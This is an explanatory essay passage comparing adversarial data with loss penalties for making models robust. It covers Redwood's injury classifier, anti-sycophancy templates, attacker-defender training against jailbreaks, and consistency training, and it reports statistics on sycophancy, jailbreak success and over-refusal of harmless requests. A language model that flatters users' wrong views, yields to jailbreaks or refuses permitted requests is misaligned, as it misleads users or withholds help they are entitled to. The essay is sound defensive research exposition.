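In September 2022, Ziegler, writing as dmz, said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been "too positive". The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it fell well short. The failure rate on random stories had not gone down, and blatant failures remained. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a colleague produced a sentence in which a character plainly dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

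Several choices in the loop may explain this. The researchers told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague, so most examples were borderline and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Many contractors also found a simple tactic that worked and kept using it. The researchers retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so a tactic could keep working for a long time. dmz suggests collecting examples in many small batches and retraining after each, so that contractors have to keep finding new weaknesses.

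This also casts doubt on whether the doubled search times show that the classifier got better at detecting injuries. dmz suspects that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the tool's text. Contractors using the tool would then take longer to find a failure, even if the classifier had become no better at detecting injuries elsewhere. Search times also doubled for contractors working by hand, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks.

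The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and the project had only about 6,000 adversarial examples written by people. In a follow-up test with the threshold raised to 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as non-injurious, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. If a model can't detect that a passage describes an injury, a few thousand corrected examples may not be enough to teach it. dmz doesn't see the project as evidence that adversarial training fails, because poor execution could explain the results.

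### Templates

For some criteria, a developer can write one template and use a program to fill it in thousands of times. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with Flan-PaLM, a family of models from 2022, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They began with 17 public data sets of short texts that people had labelled. If a data set labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can generate the true claim that the sentence is positive or the false claim that it isn't. The template then introduces an invented professor who agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks the model for its own view.

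The right answer depends only on the claim:

| Claim | User | Right answer | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | Agree | Agree |
| True | Disagrees | Agree | Disagree |
| False | Agrees | Disagree | Agree |
| False | Disagrees | Disagree | Disagree |

A sycophantic model gets the two middle rows wrong, and training on them teaches it not to follow the user. The other two rows are easy for it, but without them the model could get every example right by contradicting the user.

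The researchers also removed claims the model didn't already know to be true or false. They took 100,000 examples, deleted the user's opinion from each, and asked the model about the claim alone. If it answered wrongly, they dropped the original example from that model's training data. The right answer matches the user's opinion at random, about half the time, so a model that can't judge the claim can't work out the answer from the prompt. Unless it memorises the answers, the best it can do is give "agree" and "disagree" a probability of one half each, for an average loss of 0.69. These examples would therefore teach it to guess whenever a user states an opinion.

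The researchers mixed five parts of the filtered data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps, which took between 20 minutes and six hours depending on the size of the model. They then tested the models on 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, although the new data contained no arithmetic. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the same test when trained on unfiltered data.

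The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. The researchers suspect that it had been guessing, in which case the filter would have kept claims that it had judged correctly only by luck. Like the results with Redwood's small classifier, this suggests that corrected examples mainly help a model use what it already knows.

The gains were smaller on questions with no right answer, such as political ones, where the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. Wei and colleagues didn't test true sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise those even without a user's opinion. A model that had learned to reject every sum would therefore have passed the test. The balanced training data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

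Templates take little work, and here the public data sets already included the right answers. A later method, bias-augmented consistency training, needs no outside labels because it uses the model's own answer to the prompt without the opinion. But templated examples vary only in the ways their writer thought to vary them. In this template, every user was a professor who stated a view on a claim and then asked a multiple-choice question. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same model would flatter someone who had written a weak poem.

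### Trained attackers

A developer can also train a second model, the *attacker*, to write prompts that make the model under training, the *defender*, fail. The attacker earns a reward when the defender fails. The difficulty is deciding automatically whether it has failed. Redwood tried to avoid this problem in 2022 by rewarding a language model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often one of the classifiers had flagged a harmless snippet, and the snippets also became too similar to one another.

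Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, started from a data set in which each prompt comes with a harmless reply and a harmful one. The attacker rewrites the prompt in eight ways, and each rewrite x′ gets the score

score = log( P(harmful | x′) / P(harmless | x′) ) − α · log( P₀(harmful | x′) / P₀(harmless | x′) )

where P is the probability that the defender gives to a reply, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. Suppose a rewrite makes the harmful reply twice as probable as the harmless one in both models. With α at 0.2, the score is 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55. If the harmful reply is only half as probable as the harmless one in the reference model, the score rises to 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83. The formula therefore favours prompts that expose a weakness particular to the defender.

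The attacker then trains to prefer its best rewrite to its worst, and the defender trains to prefer the harmless reply when given the best rewrite. Both use direct preference optimisation, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. The labels come from the original data, so nobody has to judge the defender's answers. This assumes that rewriting a prompt never changes which reply is better.

The researchers compared the full method with simpler versions on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

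| Version of Mistral-7B | Harmful outputs | Harmful requests that succeed as written | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.88% | 56.25% | 20.00% |
| Preference training with no attacker | 2.12% | 32.50% | 29.33% |
| With an attacker that doesn't learn | 1.30% | 31.25% | 31.56% |
| With an attacker that learns | 0.43% | 11.25% | 40.89% |

The method worked well only when the attacker learned. When it didn't, the defender resisted direct requests hardly better than after ordinary preference training. But *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 20% to about 41%, so part of the gain in safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

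Llama-3-8B, which had already had more safety training, benefited much less. Its harmful outputs fell from 1.95% to 1.34%, the same as after preference training with no attacker. But the method reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 17.5% to 6.25%, while ordinary preference training reduced it only to 15%.

Some of the other comparisons were noisy. Wang and colleagues chose α by measuring how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's reply less harmful than the original model's. The rate was 71.67% with α at 0.1, 83.33% at 0.2 and 71.67% at 0.4. The test had only 60 prompts, so the peak at 0.2 reflects a difference of seven prompts and could easily be luck.

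Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) addressed over-refusal more directly in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender in turns, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each batch for the defender mixed harmful and harmless requests. The defender earned a reward for not helping with the harmful ones and for giving useful answers to the harmless ones, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything.

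Their defender was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 85.9% to 31.7% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. On XSTest, the test of over-refusal that Wang and colleagues also used, the defender answered 95.6% of harmless prompts both before training and after training against the smaller attacker, but 93.6% after training against the larger one. The drop was bigger on a second set of harmless prompts, from 99.2% to 88.8%. The harmless requests in the training mix probably account for much of the improvement over the earlier method, although the two projects also used different models and training methods.

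Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before training the defender, because the defender learns almost nothing from a weak attacker. The reinforcement learning scored each of the defender's replies against its group's average, so if every attack fails, all the replies earn about the same reward. In a test with three runs of each version, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with this early training and 32.1% without it, but the runs without it varied so widely that the difference is uncertain.

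### Loss of variety

A trained attacker tends to settle on a few kinds of prompt. Suppose one approach works 60% of the time and four others each work 50% of the time. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker gets the most reward by always using the first, even though the developer would learn more from seeing all five. Once the defender has learned to resist the first approach, another may become the best, but by then the attacker may have almost stopped trying the others.

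Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker narrow in this way and tried two remedies that encourage a model to choose words less predictably. The first increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The second kept the wording varied, but the attacker still used the same main strategy. They conclude that a reward for variety has to measure differences between strategies, because a model can express one strategy in many ways. They haven't yet tested such a reward.

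The narrowness may have weakened the defender too. The success rate of a set of attacks unlike those in training fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, even with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding outside examples in different styles to the defender's training, which would help even if the attacker stayed narrow. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern that their attacker, which is an ordinary language model at the start of training, may produce only a limited range of rewrites at that stage.

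People also tend to reuse tactics that work, as Redwood's contractors did. A developer can counter this by mixing sources, because a contractor, a template and a trained attacker are unlikely to miss the same failures.

### Borderline examples

Someone still has to decide whether each example meets the criterion, and search makes this harder because it produces many doubtful cases. In Redwood's project, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the random snippets in the test set and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. At that rate, about 40 of the 400 failures in the earlier example would have disputed labels. In the first round, contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but labellers marked only 46% of the resulting training examples as injurious.

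Stories can be hard to label, as one of the final classifier's two misses on random stories shows. A character tells her friend Logan that it's good to have him back, and that he didn't look so good the last time she saw him. Ziegler and colleagues thought Logan had probably been hurt or ill, but noted that he could also have been drunk. Under the written rule, the label depends on the most natural reading, and reasonable people can differ about what that is.

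When labels conflicted in the training data, a staff member's label overruled a contractor's, and a tie went to the more injurious label. The test set had no "Unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so labellers had to choose, and many borderline adversarial snippets were labelled "Yes". Each of these procedures slightly changed what counted as "injury" in training or in the test. Labelling may also get harder as the classifier improves. A researcher rated ten snippets that had got past each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had got past, and those from the later classifiers seemed somewhat less blatant.

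Automatic labels hide this problem without removing it. Wei and colleagues largely avoided it by using claims with clear right answers, but a template for tact would have no such answers to use. In Wang and colleagues' method, a rewritten prompt keeps its old label even if the rewrite has made the request ambiguous. In the Microsoft experiments, GPT-4.1 scored every reply, including those people would have disagreed about. Developers using any of these methods can still have several people independently label a sample of the examples to measure how often they disagree.

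dmz proposes reducing borderline cases by rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures they can find and by counting only injuries that the text describes vividly. Labellers would then agree more often, but under the narrower definition a sentence that only implies a death would count as safe, even though the original rule was meant to exclude such sentences.

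## When do the two approaches give the same model, and when do they differ?

For a linear model trained with squared error, adding noisy data and adding a penalty to the loss produce exactly the same model. In deep networks, the results match only roughly. Hand-edited examples can do better than either method or worse than no added data, depending on what the editors change.

### A claim, some evidence and an opinion

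Suppose a model has to judge whether a claim is true. The label y is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and the two are equally common. The model's inputs are r, which measures the evidence for the claim, and s, which measures how strongly the user agrees with it. In the training data, r and s each equal y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, so users are usually right. The user's opinion is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer right.

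The model predicts w_r · r + w_s · s, and training chooses the two weights that minimise the average squared error:

L = (w_r + w_s − 1)² + w_r² + w_s²

The first square is the error the model would make if r and s had no noise, and the other two come from the noise. The minimum is at w_r = w_s = 1/3. Evidence and opinion are equally informative in these data, so the model gives them equal weight.

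If the sign of the prediction is the verdict, the trained model is right 92% of the time on data like its training data, while a model that uses only the evidence is right 84% of the time. If users' opinions become unrelated to the truth, so that s is noise with variance 1, the evidence-only model is still right 84% of the time, but the trained model drops to 76%.

### Noise as a penalty

To make the model rely less on opinion, the developer can make many copies of each example and add fresh random noise n to s in every copy, with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². The evidence and the label stay as they were. If e is the model's error on the original example, its error on a copy is e + w_s · n, and the average squared error is

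E[ (e + w_s · n)² ] = E[e²] + 2 · w_s · E[e · n] + w_s² · E[n²] = E[e²] + τ² · w_s²

The middle term is zero because the noise has a mean of zero and is independent of e. The noisy copies therefore raise the expected loss by exactly τ² times the squared weight on s. A developer who leaves the data alone and adds λ · w_s² to the loss, with λ = τ², gets the same objective and so the same weights:

w_r = (1 + τ²) / (3 + 2τ²)  and  w_s = 1 / (3 + 2τ²)

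At τ² = 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. At τ² = 10, the weight on opinion is still 0.04. The equality holds for the average over all possible noise, so with only a few noisy copies, the data version is a rough estimate of the penalty.

The developer has to add the noise to the right feature. If they add noise with a variance of 1 to both inputs, both weights fall to 0.25, and the model still relies on the user as much as on the evidence. *Weight decay*, the thermometer example's penalty on all squared weights, has the same effect here.

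The developer can't use held-out data from the same source to choose τ². Plain training already minimises the expected error on such data, so τ² = 0 will always score best. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* warns about this problem and recommends matching the penalty to the size of the classification loss instead, as Ross and colleagues did.

### Why the match is only approximate in deep networks

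Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. (*Tikhonov regularisation* is a family of penalties on how sharply a function changes.) Take a network with one input x, output f(x) and target t, and add noise with a small variance η² to the input. Expanding f around x gives

expected loss ≈ (f − t)² + η² · [ (f′)² + (f − t) · f″ ]

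where f′ is the slope of the output and f″ its curvature. In a linear model the slope is the weight and the curvature is zero, which gives back the exact result.

For a curved function, the formula omits terms in higher powers of the noise, so it is accurate only when the noise is small. The curvature term is also a problem because it can be negative. Bishop showed that this term can be ignored at the minimum, where a sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input, up to a correction of order η². That leaves a penalty on the squared slope. But the argument assumes a very large data set and a network that has reached its best fit, so it may not hold partway through training.

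The two approaches no longer match when the noise is large. Suppose the output is zero until s reaches 1 and then rises in a straight line, f(s) = max(0, s − 1), as in a single unit of many networks. At a training example with s = 0 and target 0, the slope is zero, so a slope penalty has no effect at any λ. But if the developer adds noise that moves s up or down by 2, the output is 1 half the time and the expected loss is 0.5, so training on the noisy data would change the model.

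In *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used noise aimed at particular features to train a network to recognise which digit a person was imagining. The network used magnetic recordings of the brain, which also pick up eye movements and heartbeats. The researchers isolated those signals using separate eye and heart sensors, then mixed them back into the training recordings at varying strengths. In theory, this penalises the network's sensitivity to each kind of interference in proportion to the interference's strength. The penalty reduces to a simple slope penalty only if the network is roughly linear in those directions or already predicts the label nearly correctly. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 77.6%, on recordings from one person.

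A developer who can apply the penalty directly may not need the noise. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) argued that penalties should be the method of choice for most practical applications. He wanted to control a network's complexity, which is easier to express as a formula than a quality such as candour.

### Editing the evidence

A *counterfactual example* is a copy of a training example in which an editor changes one chosen feature and, if needed, the label. Suppose that in the original example a user agrees that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the label is +1. The editor changes the claim to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", keeps the user's agreement, and changes the label to −1.

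In the two-input model, this edit flips the sign of r and leaves s unchanged. With one edited copy for every original, the user's opinion matches the label in half of the data and opposes it in the other half, so it no longer predicts the label and the weights become (1/2, 0). Adding noise makes the opinion a weaker predictor but leaves it correlated with the label, so only infinite noise, or an infinite penalty, would give the same weights.

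The number of edited copies matters too. With one copy for every three originals, w_s is about 0.13 and the other weight is about 0.47. With three copies for every original, the other weight is the same but w_s is about −0.13, so the model counts the user's agreement as evidence against the claim. The penalty on w_s² can't cause this error, because it only shrinks w_s towards zero. Wei and colleagues avoided the error in their sycophancy templates by having the user agree with true and false claims equally often.

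The editor could also flip the user's opinion and keep the claim and the label, which also gives (1/2, 0), but someone would first have to notice that opinion is the problem. Editing the claim works even if nobody has noticed. If the model had also picked up on the user's politeness or the length of the prompt, editing the claim would remove those links too, as long as the editor left those features unchanged.

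### When the edits miss something

That advantage depends on editing all the evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out what happens otherwise. Suppose the model judges whether an argument is sound, and the evidence has two parts, the accuracy of its facts (r₁) and the quality of its logic (r₂):

r₁ = √a · y + noise  and  r₂ = √(1 − a) · y + noise

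The number a is the share of the squared signal that comes from the facts. Each noise term again has variance 1, and the two parts together contain as much information as the original r.

Suppose the editors spoil good arguments only by inserting false facts, never fallacies. Each edit then changes the label but not the logic, so logic looks as irrelevant as the user's opinion. Training gives both a weight of zero and gives the facts a weight of √a / (1 + a).

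Joshi and He test each model on data in which opinion has no connection with the truth. They define its error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the ideal evidence-only model. For the partly edited data, this comes to

test error = (1 − a) / ( 2 · (1 + a) )

With a quarter of the squared signal in the facts, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.167 for a model trained on no added data:

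| Training data or loss | Weights | Test error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data or penalty | 0.33 on evidence, 0.33 on opinion | 0.167 | 76% |
| Noise on opinion, or the equal penalty, at τ² = 1 | 0.40 on evidence, 0.20 on opinion | 0.060 | 81% |
| Edits to all the evidence | 0.50 on evidence | 0 | 84% |
| Edits to the facts only, at a = 0.25 | 0.40 on facts | 0.300 | 69% |

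Partial edits do worse than no added data whenever a is below 0.5. Joshi and He report a higher threshold, 0.767, because a calculation in their appendix mistakenly treats the edited and unedited evidence as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. Restoring the missing term gives the formula above and a threshold of 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5 when performance is measured by the share of correct verdicts. Partial edits can still do harm, as Joshi and He concluded, but over a smaller range than they reported.

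### Counterfactual edits in language data

Joshi and He then looked for the same failure in real text. In their main task, from a data set called SNLI, a model has to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the violin outdoors" implies "A woman is making music". Changing "making music" to "asleep" makes the second sentence contradict the first.

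They sorted existing human edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing words or adding a negation. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 original examples and 700 edited copies of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary examples. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs:

| Training examples | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negations |
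|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| With insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind and hurt on the others. The largest drop was on the negation test, but it is also the least certain because that test had only 80 examples. Results also varied by task. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, edits that replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of test, but edits that added or removed negations lowered it slightly on two.

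Joshi and He held the number of examples at 1,400 and found that the more types of edit they included, the better the model did on MNLI, a different data set for the same sentence task. Collecting more edited data was less effective. Edits helped on MNLI only up to about 2,000 training examples, beyond which the same number of ordinary examples worked better. Joshi and He suspect that editors keep making the same kinds of change, so a larger collection adds little variety. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on the full collection of edits, compared with 73.8% after training on ordinary examples.

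The edits also strengthened a spurious pattern in the ordinary data, where a second sentence containing a word such as "not" was more likely to be a contradiction. On MNLI sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

A developer can limit this damage by mixing in more ordinary examples. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits, the model trained on insertions scored 77.25% on negations, the same as a model trained without edits.

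### What a developer needs to know

To use a penalty of this kind, a developer has to name the unwanted feature and measure it. This can be easy if the developer already knows where the feature is. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* describes pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in testing, and an ordinary network got only 55% of the test pictures right. Penalising reliance on the corners, without editing any pictures, raised accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained without the squares.

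A developer can use counterfactual examples that change the label without knowing which shortcuts the model might take, but the editors have to vary every feature that matters. Nobody has a complete list of those features for a criterion such as tact. An editor who makes replies tactless only by adding insults will teach the model to avoid insults, and the model may then give less weight to timing or to whether the user asked for criticism. To guard against this, the developer can assign different kinds of edit to different people and test on kinds that were absent from training.

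With sycophancy, the developer already knows that the unwanted feature is the user's opinion and can change it in the text. Adding or reversing that opinion while keeping the correct answer leaves the evidence intact, which avoids the problem of partial edits. Measuring how much the model relies on the opinion is harder, as the mixed results with probes showed.

### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

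Most direct comparisons of data and penalties come from image classification. Image researchers use *adversarial training* to mean finding the small change to each picture that raises the loss most, then training the model on the changed picture with its original label. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst change raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. Instead of searching for that change, a developer can add the sum to the loss as a *gradient penalty*.

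Searching for the worst change has a different effect from adding random noise. In the two-input model, an attacker who can move s by up to ε turns a squared error of e² into

( |e| + ε · |w_s| )²

Multiplying this out gives a term proportional to |w_s|. Random noise doesn't produce this term because its upward and downward changes cancel on average. For small ε, training against the attacker therefore penalizes the weight more than training with random noise of the same size.

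*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* compared a gradient penalty with adversarial training in 2018 on small pictures of digits and letters. The gradient penalty did slightly better against changes designed to fool an undefended model, but adversarial training did better on the harder test, where the changes were designed to fool the defended model itself. That version of adversarial training used only one search step per picture, so it was weak by later standards.

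The methods came closer on a larger scale. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a modern image model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Pixel values in these photographs run from 0 to 255, and the table gives accuracy when an attacker can change each value by a limited amount:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
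|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

An ordinary model scored 84.2% on unchanged photographs and 0% under every attack. Training with the penalty took about 63% as long per batch as adversarial training. The comparison may favor the penalty on the smaller changes, because the adversarial training always used changes of up to 4.

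Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties uncompetitive on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to networks built from units like max(0, s − 1), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. When they gave an older network smooth units, the penalty worked nearly as well as adversarial training. With the original units, the penalty sharply reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs and barely improved resistance to attack. A developer who uses a gradient penalty may therefore have to change the network as well as the loss.

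A penalty that takes little compute can match a search that takes much more, if the changes to the picture are small enough. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) use the pattern of units that are active for a given picture to find the directions in which a network is most sensitive. Their penalty takes about as much compute as 2.8 search steps. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it matched adversarial training with 40 search steps for changes of up to 1.2% of the picture's overall magnitude, and training with 3 steps for changes of up to 2%. It did worse for changes larger than those. They tested it only on MNIST and don't claim the same limits hold for more detailed pictures.

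Bishop's expansion would suggest this pattern, since a slope describes a function only near the point where it is measured. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reviews methods for language models and similarly concludes that penalties usually take less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

Image results are only a rough guide to sycophancy, though, because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, while text changes by whole words. A penalty on a language model therefore has to measure slopes or distances among the numbers that represent those words inside the network. Training on outputs can change those numbers differently from a penalty on activations. Adding "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" to a prompt may not be a small change in those numbers.

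## Which did better when both were tried on the same problem?

Neither approach has won every direct comparison. In a 2025 test on language models, training on corrected examples and penalizing activations reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. The corrected examples were much better at stopping *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On image classifiers with planted shortcuts, corrected examples and the best penalty nearly tied in 2022. In 2025, a method that generates its own corrected examples beat a penalty on four of five data sets.

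### One set of prompts, two training signals

Language models often answer a question well on its own but badly when the prompt includes something irrelevant, such as the user's guess. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs each *clean prompt*, a request on its own, with a *wrapped prompt*, the same request with a misleading cue added. For example, the clean prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" might become "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" If the model answers the clean prompt correctly, it should answer the wrapped one the same way.

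*Bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT, uses the answer as training data:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its reply.
2. Add a cue to the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded reply to the wrapped prompt.

BCT uses the ordinary language-model loss, so it is a form of adversarial data generation in which the model supplies its own labels. Someone still has to check that the model behaves well on the clean prompts, because BCT trains it to reproduce its replies to them, including the bad ones.

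Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed BCT on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Before training, the model chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often if the user suggested it. After BCT, the difference was 3 points. Fine-tuning on replies to clean prompts alone reduced it only to 16, so most of the improvement came from pairing those replies with prompts containing a suggested answer. The suggestions in training were random, so some were right, as in Wei and colleagues' templates. Across eight kinds of cue that were absent from training, BCT reduced the average effect from 43 points to 27.

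Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with a penalty of their own, *activation consistency training*, or ACT. It measures how far apart the model's activations are on the two prompts:

P(θ) = average over t and l of ‖ h(wrapped; θ, t, l) − h(clean; θ₀, t, l) ‖²

Here h is the list of activations after layer l at position t in the text, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences. θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before training. The activations on the clean prompt stay fixed, so training can reduce the penalty only by moving the activations on the wrapped prompt towards them. ACT doesn't use replies.

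The researchers multiplied this penalty by 10⁻⁴, whereas BCT's loss had a weight of 1. They found that the small weight worked well for models of every size they tried, and that even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

The average covers only the words that both prompts end with, which in the example is the whole question about Australia. The words are identical, but their activations differ because each position also carries information about the text before it, including the remark about Sydney. When the researchers tried to match the activations at every position, training became unstable. The drawback of using only the shared ending is that if a jailbreak adds text after the request, that ending may be as short as the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves very little for ACT to compare.

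Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations could work in principle. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. It then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they applied ACT to every layer. Training with ACT raised the same model's figure to 64%, a gain about two-fifths as large as the one from overwriting every layer.

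Both methods used the same generated pairs of prompts, so the experiment tests whether a developer who already has these pairs should train on the replies or on the activations. It doesn't show what a developer would lose by skipping the adversarial prompts, because both ACT and BCT require them.

### Sycophancy

The researchers trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They also tried direct preference optimisation, with the reply to the clean prompt as the preferred reply and the reply to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. Lastly, they tried ordinary fine-tuning on *stale data*, meaning replies written by an older model, using replies that Chua and colleagues had already collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

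The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested. The last part of each Gemma model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | Preference pairs | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
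| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

ACT did better on three models and BCT on two, and the gap was never more than 2.5 points. Accuracy on the unmodified questions was also similar, and it rose slightly on the two larger Gemma models after either kind of training. The increase is odd for ACT, because the method never shows the model an answer. The researchers guess that learning to ignore irrelevant text leaves more attention for the relevant text, or that ACT just prepares the model for multiple-choice questions.

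I would not read "about equal" as "interchangeable", however.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, ACT gained 0.7 points, which could be chance, and accuracy on unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT gained 3.2 points on the same model and lost about one point of accuracy. The test also didn't include cases where the user was right.

The source of the training replies mattered more than the choice between BCT and ACT. Stale replies can harm a model because they may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, or may be worse than what the current model could write. After training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 66.4% of the unmodified questions correctly, a loss of 24 points, and it also became more sycophantic. BCT avoids both problems because the developer collects new replies from the current model each time.

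Training on preference pairs gave inconsistent results. It was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became much more sycophantic than before training. This happened even though the preferred replies came from the same source as the replies used in BCT.

### Jailbreaks

For the second experiment, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

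| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Preference pairs | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Stale data | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on all five models, though the gap varied. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, ACT cut the jailbreak success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut the rates to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

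Models refused more harmless requests after BCT than after ACT. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on jailbreaks, because the two sets of harmless requests contained only 86 and 105 prompts. On the larger set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95.2% of requests after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. On the smaller set, the figures were 81.4% and 77.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash also labeled which replies were refusals, and the researchers agreed with its labels on 79% of a deliberately difficult sample.

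Some of the over-refusal resulted from the researchers' choices. For each method, they trained several versions and kept the one with the best *harmonic mean* of safety and helpfulness, an average that stays low if either number is low. Other versions of BCT refused fewer harmless requests but also stopped fewer jailbreaks. The researchers also left out the usual remedy, mixing in harmless requests as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation.

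With ACT, this model refused less, but the share of harmless requests it answered still fell by 5.5 points. On three of the four Gemma models, that share rose slightly. The researchers speculate that ACT teaches a model to be cautious about judging a prompt unsafe, so it misses many jailbreaks but rarely mistakes a harmless request for one.

Stale data did surprisingly well here, scoring 86 on the harmonic mean of the table's two averages, ahead of BCT at 84 and ACT at 73. But the stale replies came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation of the same model, which is a much better source than GPT-3.5 Turbo. So old data isn't always harmful, and the sycophancy result may be due more to the use of GPT-3.5 Turbo than to the data's age.

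Training with ACT and BCT together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The researchers suspect that the BCT gradient overwhelmed ACT's because ACT had a small weight. They reused the best settings from the separate runs and didn't search for a better balance, so this is weak evidence against combining the two.

### Different changes inside the model

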